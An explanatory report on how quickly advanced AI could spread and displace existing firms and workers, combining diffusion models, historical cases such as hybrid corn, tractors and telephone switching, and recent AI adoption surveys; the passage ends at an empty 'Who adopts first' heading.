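# How fast advanced AI could spread and displace existing firms, industries and institutions

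## What does it mean for AI to spread and overtake, and how is speed measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing illness or planning a delivery route. Economists, engineers and forecasters have estimated how quickly advanced AI could spread through an economy, and how quickly firms and industries built around it could outgrow existing ones. Their estimates range from a few years to many decades. Some of this range reflects real disagreement, but some arises because people use the same words for different events or measure speed in ways that can't be compared.

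Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users and uses after someone has shown that it works. An incumbent is the firm, technology, occupation or institution that does a job now. Displacement is the incumbent's loss of that job to a newcomer. A newcomer can grow alongside an incumbent without displacing it.

### Capability, use, depth and displacement

Suppose an AI system can draft a commercial lease as well as a solicitor can. This is a capability, and it may exist in only one laboratory. The breadth of adoption is the share of law firms that use such a system at all, and the depth of adoption is the share of their drafting that it does. Displacement occurs when solicitors lose the work of drafting leases. Years may pass between one stage and the next.

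*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in common products, and when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. Forecasters often ignore the gaps between these stages. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, while economists mostly forecast the effects. So a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The study also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that match people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates now look outdated,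 but some of the 69-year gap between them reflects the extra time that deployment takes. Some is probably due to wording, since the study also lists the gap as an example of how the phrasing of a question changes the answer.

Radiology illustrates how AI can become highly capable at a job's tasks without displacing the people who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged people to stop training radiologists because he thought deep learning would outdo them within five years. In a slide talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan contrasts that advice with projections that the profession will grow for decades, and adds that nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists still beat the software. This is only one occupation, and its growth is a projection, but the case does show that a test score alone is not enough to predict when displacement will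 happen. The essay behind the talk, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, making products and deciding to use them. The slides match methods with benchmarks, products with trials of how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and the later stage in which users adapt what they do with economic statistics.

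The breadth of adoption is easier to measure than its depth. Comin and Mestieri (2014) explain in *Technology Diffusion* that economists have traditionally divided the number of adopters by the number of potential adopters, so a company counts the same whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. Comin and Mestieri instead count how much the technology is used. Card payments per head, for instance, equal the fraction of people who hold a card multiplied by the number of payments each holder makes. If 60% of people hold a card and each pays with it 50 times a year, that is 30 payments per head. If payments per cardholder stayed the same, new cardholders could raise the figure to 50 at most, so any further growth would have to come from people using their cards more often.

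Depth of AI use has no standard unit. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on records of the business version of ChatGPT, uses several measures: messages per employee, active users per employee, messages per active user, and the volume of text the model generates per employee. Measures of breadth and depth can give opposite results. Larger firms in these data were more likely to adopt the product, but those that did used it less per employee. There is also a theoretical reason to expect depth to change in jumps, which a survey that asked only whether people use AI would miss. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who divides limited time between doing tasks and supervising an AI tool. Near the point where handing over everything becomes worthwhile, a small improvement in the tool can turn partial use into complete use, while other jobs stay as they were.

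*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the breadth, depth and effects of AI use between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and more than 90% reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years. These figures are a year old, and hours of use understate depth if a person can start an AI agent in a minute and leave it to work all afternoon. Executives reporting on AI inside their own firms may also miss customers lost to a rival that uses AI better, which is one of the main ways displacement could happen.

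### Growth rates, doubling times and ceilings

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. An economy that produces 100 units and grows 3% a year produces 103 after one year and 134 after ten. It reaches 200 after a little over 23 years, which is its doubling time. If growth compounds continuously at a rate g, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by g. For slow growth the annual and continuous rates are nearly equal (3% a year is a continuous rate of 2.96%), but the gap widens as growth speeds up. Something that doubles every year grows 100% a year, at a continuous rate of 69%. Over a decade, an industry with a doubling time of one year grows about a thousandfold, while one with a doubling time of five years grows fourfold.

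Growth is faster than exponential when the growth rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½ years and so on, and their total never exceeds eight years. Mathematically, the quantity becomes infinite at eight years. No physical quantity does that, so some limit outside the formula must intervene first, but the formula can't be used to predict which limit or when.

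Shrinking doubling times appear in real data. Sarma and colleagues describe how the evaluation group METR measures the length of software task, in hours of a human professional's time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the later data suggested a faster pace. This pattern fits growth with ever-shorter doubling times, but it fits a single switch from one exponential to a steeper one equally well, and a handful of doublings is too few to distinguish between them. The metric also measures capability, so it provides no direct information about use.

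Most diffusion ends at a ceiling, the highest level that adoption or output can reach. The usual picture is the S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and its usual formula is the logistic curve:

growth rate of y = k × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. If k is 50% a year and the ceiling is 80% of firms, the number of users grows at 49% a year when 2% of firms use the technology. Growth falls to 25% a year when 40% of firms use it, halfway to the ceiling, and to 5% when 72% do.

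The same arithmetic explains why early data are a poor guide to where a curve will stop. At 1% adoption, a technology with a ceiling of 20% grows at 47.5% a year and one with a ceiling of 100% grows at 49.5%. Few adoption surveys could detect the difference. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of S-curves that coincide exactly until each reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect early measurements would not reveal the ceiling. Early figures on AI adoption are therefore much better evidence of speed than of how far adoption will go.

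### The overtaking rule

Suppose now that a newcomer and an incumbent each grow at a constant rate, g for the newcomer and h for the incumbent. After t years the newcomer is e^(gt) times its starting size and the incumbent is e^(ht) times its own. Divide one by the other:

newcomer ÷ incumbent = (starting ratio) × e^((g − h)t)

If an entrant grows at a continuous rate g and a larger incumbent grows at a slower rate h, the ratio of the entrant's size to the incumbent's grows at g − h. The entrant catches up after a time of ln(R) / (g − h), where R is how many times larger the incumbent is at the start.

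Suppose AI-based firms produce 1% of an economy's output, and the incumbents, which produce the rest, grow 3% a year. The incumbents start 99 times larger, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.6. If the AI-based firms' output doubles every year, their continuous growth rate exceeds the incumbents' by 0.69 − 0.03 = 0.66, so they reach half of all output after 4.6 / 0.66, or about 7 years. If their output doubles every five years, the difference is only 0.11, and they take about 42 years.

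| Newcomer's doubling time | Years to reach half, starting from 1% | Years to reach half, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 10 |
| 2 years | 14 | 22 |
| 5 years | 42 | 63 |
| 10 years | 116 | 174 |

If the fastest-growing newcomer starts ten times smaller, it takes three and a half years longer to catch up. Growth rates matter far more, and a newcomer whose doubling time is 23 years or longer never catches up.

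The newcomer's share of the total follows an S-curve, even though both parties grow exponentially. If s is the share, the rule implies that s changes at the rate (g − h) × s × (1 − s), which is the logistic formula with a ceiling of 100%. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives this equation for two kinds of trading behaviour that expand in proportion to their size and success, and *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives it for a better product that replaces older ones. A flattening market-share curve is therefore not evidence that the newcomer's own growth has slowed, since the newcomer may just have little market left to take.

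Such a takeover would show up late in national statistics. Schweitzer (2019), in *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings*, points out that a share rises only while its owner grows faster than average, and that the average growth rate rises as fast growers make up more of the total. In the example with yearly doubling, total output grows 4% in the first year, which is hard to tell from a good year without AI. It grows 15% in the fifth year and about 50% at the crossing point.

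Incumbents can also be overtaken without being displaced. When the newcomer draws level after seven years, the incumbents in the example are 23% larger than when they started, and in the 42-year case they are about three and a half times their starting size. Schweitzer's competition equation has losers because it describes shares of a fixed whole. For example, a country needs only so many commercial leases a year, so any share AI gains is work that solicitors lose. Where total output can expand, overtaking leads to displacement only through some further mechanism, such as competition for the same customers, land or electricity.

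The rule also rests on assumptions that often fail in practice. It assumes that both growth rates are constant. A newcomer starting from 1% has to double its size relative to the incumbents between six and seven times to overtake them. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a quarter longer than the one before, this takes nearly 14 years. If each later doubling instead takes a quarter less time, it takes about three and a half. The rule also assumes no ceiling on the newcomer's share, but a newcomer able to do only the tasks that make up 40% of output will never reach half, however fast it starts. Finally, the rule assumes that the incumbents do not react. If they adopted AI and raised their growth from 3% to 40% a year, a newcomer doubling yearly would need 13 years instead of 7 to overtake them. AI would then have spread further but displaced fewer of the old firms,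 though perhaps no fewer of their workers.

Comparing how fast technologies spread requires a common measure. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, use turnover time, the years a new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of a market. On a logistic curve, this is within 5% of the time from 1% to 50%, so the middle column of the table can also serve as a rough list of turnover times.

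Measured speed still depends on what one counts. After American regulators required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but it took ten years for them to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%. Sales are a flow, while the fleet is a stock that changes slowly because old cars last. In Brazil, flex-fuel cars, which run on petrol or ethanol, made up about 90% of new car sales in 2009. In 2010 they were 40% of registered cars, and the domestic ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Depending on the measure, that transition could have been called nearly finished or barely begun. Figures on AI can be misread in the same way, since new subscriptions and new software projects are flows, while the procedures, contracts and machinery of existing firms are stocks.

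### Three families of model

Attempts to forecast the speed of AI's spread belong to three families, which differ in what they hold fixed.

- Adoption curves fit an S-shape to the record of a technology's users and extend it. They can answer when a given share of possible users will have taken the technology up, provided the ceiling is known or guessed well. Most of them count breadth, and they take the set of possible users as given.
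- Growth models calculate how fast output or capability can expand when part of what an economy or a research programme produces goes back into producing more. They can answer how short the newcomer's doubling time could become, and which scarce input would lengthen it. They need not contain any incumbents, so on their own they cannot tell who loses.
- Competition models follow rivals that draw on the same customers or resources. They can answer whether the incumbent shrinks, survives at a smaller share or catches up by adopting the technology, but they usually take the size of the newcomer's advantage as an input.

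## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and what models describe it?

Researchers published the best-known adoption-curve models between 1957 and 1971 and tested them on records of seed corn, locomotives, household appliances and steelmaking. All of the models produce S-curves, but they differ in what drives adoption, and therefore in what would speed it up or stop it early.

### Profit and the spread of hybrid corn

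Hybrid corn is maize grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines. It yields about 15 to 20% more than the open-pollinated varieties that American farmers grew before the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to adoption in each state and crop-reporting district. Each curve had three parameters: the origin (the date adoption began), the slope (the speed of adoption) and the ceiling (the final level of adoption). He attributed differences in all three largely to profitability.

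Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, dates the start of hybrid corn adoption in each area to the year when hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not until after 1948. Much of this delay came from the supply of seed rather than farmers' reluctance to plant it. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and few good ones for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Seed companies also went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most.

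Once farmers could buy suitable hybrid seed, they switched faster where they gained more. A 15 to 20% increase in yield adds 7.5 to 10 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that yields 20. The maximum share of corn land planted with hybrids differed for the same reason. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but their share had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

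Griliches conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers usually went together, so slow adoption might have reflected poverty or lack of schooling rather than low returns. His best evidence against this explanation came from the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow although the farmers were not especially poor.

### Imitation between firms

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve important innovations spread through the brewing, coal, steel and railway industries. In his model, a firm becomes more likely to adopt a technique as more of its competitors use it. The likelihood also rises with the technique's profitability and falls with the size of the investment it requires. With some technical assumptions, the number of adopters follows a logistic curve over time.

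Metcalfe reports in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and that profitability and cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in speed. The equation behind the second result has six fitted numbers (a constant for each industry and two shared coefficients) for only twelve innovations, so a close fit was likely.

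*Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* (Mansfield, 1965) later measured how fast the switch from steam to diesel spread across railways and within each one. It took about fifteen years for all the major American railways to begin using diesel locomotives. In a sample of thirty railways, diesels took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% of a company's locomotives. Six railways did it in three or four years, and three needed fourteen or more.

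### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass applied a similar idea to households in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F be the fraction of eventual buyers who already own a product. The Bass model is then:

rate of change of F = (p + qF) × (1 − F)

The last term is the fraction of people who have not yet bought. The coefficient p is their tendency to buy regardless of what others do, for example because of advertising. The coefficient q measures imitation, so its effect grows with the number of owners. If p is zero, the formula reduces to the logistic curve, which cannot start from zero owners because there would be nobody to imitate.

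Suppose p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. At launch, 3% of eventual users adopt per year. When 10% have adopted, each remaining person's chance of adopting has risen to 6.8% a year, and the overall adoption rate is 6.1% of eventual users a year. The overall rate peaks after ln(q/p) / (p + q) years, which is 2.54 / 0.41, or about 6.2. By then (q − p) / 2q, or 46%, have adopted, and new adopters are arriving at 11% of the eventual total a year. After that, adoption slows because the shrinking pool of non-users outweighs the growing pressure to imitate. Going from 10% to 90% takes about nine and a half years.

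These results are sensitive to p. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* list average values of p from 0.0007 to 0.03 and of q from 0.38 to 0.53, so the example combines the highest average p with the lowest average q. With the notes' averages for developed countries (p = 0.001, q = 0.51), the peak comes after about 12 years instead of 6, even though imitation is stronger. A technology can therefore have few adopters for many years, and appear to have failed, before imitation speeds up its spread.

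Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. But most past data come from products that succeeded, as Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn note in *The Bass Model*, so a forecaster who borrows p and q from them assumes the new product will succeed too. The basic model also treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision, assumes a fixed number of eventual buyers and ignores rival and complementary products. It therefore describes someone's first purchase of a television much better than it describes a company that gradually hands over more of its work to a machine.

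### Substitution of one technology for another

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric modelled replacement directly in 1971. They plotted F / (1 − F), where F is now the newcomer's share of a market, on a logarithmic scale against time and found that it tended to follow a straight line. Since F / (1 − F) is the newcomer's size divided by the incumbent's, a straight line means that the gap between their growth rates stays constant, as in the overtaking rule of the previous section.

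Fisher and Pry examined dozens of cases, from margarine replacing butter to oxygen furnaces replacing the Bessemer process in steelmaking. They concluded that the rest of a substitution could be forecast reliably once the replacement had 3 to 5% of the market, according to *The Dynamics of Competition and of the Diffusion of Innovations* (Utterback, Pistorius and Yilmaz, 2018). That would make AI's spread fairly easy to forecast, but the method assumes that the substitution will run to completion.

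Utterback and colleagues also object to treating every new technology as a threat to the old one. Nineteenth-century companies cut ice from ponds in winter and stored it for the summer. When steam-powered machines began making ice year-round, demand for harvested ice tripled, because cheap and dependable ice encouraged people to use refrigeration more. Delivered ice of both kinds was reduced to small niches only after electric refrigerators arrived. A substitution curve fitted to the early market shares would have shown harvested ice losing share during its sellers' best years.

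### Adopters who gain different amounts

S-curves can also arise without imitation. The economic historian Paul David argued in the 1960s that potential adopters differ in how much they stand to gain, and that each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. Adoption then spreads because the technology becomes cheaper or better, or the old method becomes more expensive.

Suppose a machine would save the average firm £100,000 over the machine's life, and savings across firms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £30,000. The machine costs £160,000 at first and becomes £10,000 cheaper every year. At the start, only the 2% of firms with the largest savings buy it. The share reaches 16% after three years, 50% after six, 84% after nine and 98% after twelve. Because most firms' savings are close to the average, a steady fall in price produces an S-shaped adoption curve.

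Imitation and differing gains lead to opposite forecasts when the price stops changing steadily. If the price stays at £130,000, adoption driven by gains stops at 16%, whereas adoption driven by imitation continues. If it suddenly drops to £70,000, the share of firms that would gain jumps to 84%, but adoption by imitation would still take years to spread among them. Metcalfe emphasises that we can't tell from the shape of a past adoption curve which process produced it.

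The spread of hybrid corn seems to have depended on both the size of the gains and how quickly farmers learned about them. Adoption was faster where gains were larger, but almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids on the first try, even where they were clearly profitable. Farmers seem to have been learning whether the seed worked, which a model leaves out if it assumes everyone already knows his own gain. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both future costs and how quickly users will find out what a technology is worth to them.

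### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A low ceiling on adoption barely slows early growth, as the previous section showed, and a slightly faster start can make the ceiling hard to detect for years. Suppose two technologies follow logistic curves, and 1% of firms use each at the start. Use of the first initially grows 55% a year and has a ceiling of 30% of firms. Use of the second initially grows 50% a year and has a ceiling of 100%.

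| Year | Adoption with a 30% ceiling | Adoption with a 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| 6 | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 22.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 29.8% | 94.8% |

For five years the two curves stay within half a percentage point of each other, well inside the margin of error of a survey of 1,000 firms. At the 3 to 5% share that Fisher and Pry thought sufficient, they are about a quarter of a point apart. A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will be right about one curve but will overestimate the other's ceiling by a factor of more than three. Western Nebraska's corn fields show that such a low ceiling is possible.

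*Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that when studies estimate the ceiling on adoption from the data, the estimate is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. A fitted curve can therefore make growth look about to end simply because the data end there. The estimated strength of imitation also tends to fall as researchers add later years.

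Adoption ceilings also change over time. Griliches expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to change as breeders improved the hybrids. Metcalfe notes that if a ceiling grows exponentially, adoption eventually grows at the same rate and never levels off. Incumbent technologies can improve too, as sailing ships did when they faced competition from steamships, which lowers the newcomer's ceiling or delays its reaching that ceiling. Any estimate of how far AI will spread therefore needs evidence about which tasks it can do profitably.

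### Adoption across countries

The models so far describe spread within one country or industry. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

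Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the end date of the data, since nobody could observe a 45-year lag by 2003 for a technology invented in 1980. But the fall in lags is large, and Comin and Mestieri found a related pattern in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in when they first adopted new technologies, but the gap in how intensively they used them widened. In an early working version, they attributed 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two changes together, though that figure depends on the assumptions of a growth model.

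A technology that reaches every country within a few years might therefore still do most of its work in a handful of them.

### Three slow displacements

#### Electric motors and factory steam engines

Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power used in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to supply half. By the overtaking rule, going from 5% to 50% in twenty years means electric power doubled relative to its rivals about every 4.7 years.

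The main obstacle to electrification was the design of existing factories. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But few owners would scrap a serviceable building, and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories.

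David calculates that the growth of electric motor capacity accounts statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Electric motors replaced steam engines on the factory floor, though steam continued to drive turbines in the power stations that supplied the motors.

#### Tractors and farm horses

American farms had almost no tractors in 1910 and more than four million in 1960. Over the same period, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from well over 20 million to about 3 million. Because tractors were stronger than horses, economists often cited the half-century transition as evidence of ignorance or other barriers to adoption.

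Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri disputed this in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014). They built a model in which farmers know what tractors can do and choose the cheaper method each year, and it reproduced the actual path of adoption. Early tractors were poor, and their quality kept improving. More important, horses need a lot of human labour, so they remained competitive until farm wages rose. Of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the view that spread follows costs. It also means that an incumbent technology can survive for decades simply because the workers who operate it earn low wages.

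#### Automatic switching and telephone operators

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone switch in 1891, and some independent companies soon used it. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, began to install automatic switching only in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) explains that AT&T had built its billing, equipment and customer service around the operators who connected calls, so it had to redesign much of its system before it could replace them. Automatic exchanges first paid off in large cities, where the number of possible connections made manual switching especially costly, and spread to smaller places as their cost fell.

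Automating the telephone network took most of a century, but the change was abrupt in any one city because an exchange usually switched over on a set date. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that automated at different times between 1920 and 1940, when AT&T mechanised more than half the network. Automation eliminated most operators' jobs, but later generations of young women were no less likely to work, because clerical and service jobs grew. Existing operators, however, were more likely to be in lower-paid work or have no job ten years later.

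In two of these cases, people had to rebuild something around the technology before it could spread, and in the third, prices and wages had to shift first. Slow-moving news about the invention, which simple contagion models emphasise, was not the main cause of any of the delays. AI may not face all the same obstacles, since a program needs no new factory floor, but companies may well have to be redesigned to use it.

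### A model of AI booms and busts

*Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) found only a limited number of studies that formally model how AI itself spreads. One of them applied the Bass model to American AI patents, and another fitted an epidemic model to data on more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

Roman and Bertolotti's own model follows a network of related technologies instead of a population of users. Each technology grows logistically towards a ceiling, which rises as neighbouring technologies advance, much as better chips make new software possible. They call the strength of this effect the diffusion rate, but it measures spillovers between technologies, not the spread of one technology among its users. In a simulation of ten technologies, slow growth with strong spillovers lasted longer and reached a higher level than fast growth with weak spillovers.

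They then add supply, demand and investment. Investment raises supply, supply uses up demand, and successful sales attract more investment. For a single product with a fixed ceiling, the market settles down if investment's response to sales is below a threshold and goes through regular cycles if it is above. When the products are joined in a network with strong spillovers, irregular booms and busts appear even at a fifth of that threshold. This may be because the threshold is inversely proportional to the ceiling, so a rising ceiling can make a previously stable response unstable. Each boom is generally larger than the last, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Roman and Bertolotti suggest that AI could go through such a collapse, a new "AI winter" like the one in the 1980s, when funding and interest dried up.

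This is a possible mechanism, not a forecast, because Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's parameters to illustrate its behaviour and did not estimate them from the AI industry. Their closest match for the boom-and-bust pattern is trading in non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership), and they judged the resemblance by eye. People buy these tokens largely to resell them, so they are a poor guide to the spread of tools that people use for work. Internet use kept growing after the dot-com crash of 2000, so a bust in AI investment could slow the technology's spread without reversing it.

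## How fast is AI being adopted, and what had forecasters expected?

The US Census Bureau produces the most frequent official count of AI use. Every two weeks it sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000 reply, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve. In September 2023 the bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question to "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. The jump came from the new wording, which allowed a builder who used AI only to write advertisements, for example, to answer yes.

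Adoption has kept growing under the new wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) charts the bureau's data, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, a doubling time of about 21 months. Under the old wording, the share grew 68% in the year to September 2025, a doubling time of 16 months, but the two questions cover different uses, so we can't tell from these figures whether growth has slowed. Later figures may not be comparable either, because from 19 October 2026, under a presidential order, the bureau asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

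Like most early adoption data, these figures don't establish the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually use AI. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the November and October figures, reaches half of all firms around the end of 2028. A curve with a ceiling of 40% reaches about 36% in the autumn of that year. Both curves give about 21% for the spring of 2026, when the bureau measured 19.8%. Firms' reasons for not adopting AI are better evidence about the ceiling. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that most American non-adopters say AI does not apply to their operations. In *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*, Friesen (2026) reports that 52.7% of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI in 2026, although planned use had more than doubled since 2024. These answers reflect owners' views of today's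 tools and may change.

### Individuals

Within three years, 53% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had taken up generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by a Stanford University institute. This is the best-known figure for individual adoption, and people often mistake it for a global one. It counts any use, at home or at work. By May 2026 the share had reached 62%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which tracks several surveys.

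The AI Index finds that AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. It measures each from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because a household had to buy a computer to count as a PC adopter, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025.

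Still, generative AI spread faster than past adoption curves suggested. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted a trend to how long earlier household technologies took to spread in the United States. Extended to 2022, the trend implied that a new technology would take about 12 years to reach half of households. Generative AI reached half of working-age adults in a quarter of that time. The difference between counting adults and counting households is too small to explain the gap.

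Use at work has spread more slowly. In the Real-Time Population Survey, run by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and two universities, 31% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2024 and 41% a year later. Of the three newer surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows, two show use at work still rising towards 50% and one shows it falling. In a European Central Bank survey published in November 2026, 44% of employed people in the euro area used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily, as reported in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

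### Why the figures differ so much

All the estimates in this table date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026. All but the last are for the United States.

| What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work on every day of the past week | 12% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
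| Workers who use generative AI for work at all | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models, according to its executives | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI, according to its executives | 78% |
| Organisations using AI in at least one function, in a worldwide McKinsey survey | 88% |

Allen attributes most of the difference between adoption estimates to firm size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56%. If all the large firms used AI and no others did, fewer than 1% of firms would use it, but most workers would have an employer that did. McKinsey's survey groups organisations by revenue, and its smallest group, those under $100 million, would include nearly all the businesses in the Census sample.

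Firm size can't explain the whole gap, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to extra AI questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting the answers by employment raised the measured adoption rate from 18% to 32%. The executives' figure of 78% is also weighted by employment and dates from the same winter, so a gap of 46 percentage points remains unexplained.

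Part of the remaining gap comes from what counts as AI, since only 54% of workers had an employer that used language models. Others worked for firms that used something else, such as older machine-learning software for processing data. Allen suggests three other causes. Respondents who remember the Census Bureau's narrower question may still take the new one to mean substantial use. Around 10% of the Bureau's respondents don't know whether their business uses AI, and senior executives may feel pressure to say that theirs does. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. The lower figures are probably more useful for forecasting displacement, because a firm that has tried a chatbot once has not yet changed how it works.

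Yotzov and colleagues collected the executives' answers for the United States as part of their four-country survey. Central banks recruited most of the respondents by telephone and paid them nothing, which makes it harder for impostors to take part than in paid online panels, where they can be a majority. In the newest wave, 78% of firms used AI, up from 69%, according to an account of the revised paper by Orrell (2026) in *The Daily Scrape*, a newsletter on AI and work. The match with the earlier American figure is a coincidence. The wave apparently ran from May to July 2026 and added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. Firms in Mexico and South Africa had the lowest rates of all seven countries, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the rise.

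### How much of the work AI does

Multiplying the share of workers who use AI by the average share of their work it helps with gives the share of all work that AI assists. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to the figure Todd (2026) uses to score forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If the 41% of workers who used generative AI did all of those tasks, it helped them with about 14% of their work on average. This is only a rough estimate because the 5.7% and 41% figures may be based on different definitions.

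AI use is also limited within the firms that have adopted it. Of the firms that Bonney and colleagues counted as users, 57% had AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Two-thirds used it only to assist people with tasks. The researchers also found employees using AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, so some employees use AI without their firm having decided to adopt it. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, were rarer still. In the 2025 McKinsey data that the AI Index reproduces, in almost every function fewer than 10% of organisations had scaled up agents. Agents have improved a great deal since, so that figure is probably the most outdated one here.

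An average also hides a few very heavy users. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults between June and August 2026, about 20,000 of them workers. Of the workers, 55% did not use AI regularly for their jobs, while a third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers. The exact shares are uncertain, because the sample came from an online panel rather than a random draw and people are poor judges of time saved. If the concentration is roughly right, a survey of typical users will miss most of what AI is doing.

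Use per person also appears to have grown faster than the number of users. Epoch AI cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the volume of text passing through the company's systems rose fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. The number of ChatGPT users rose about threefold in that time, so volume per user may have grown by a factor of up to 20. Some of that growth comes from the models giving longer answers rather than doing more work.

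### Who adopts first

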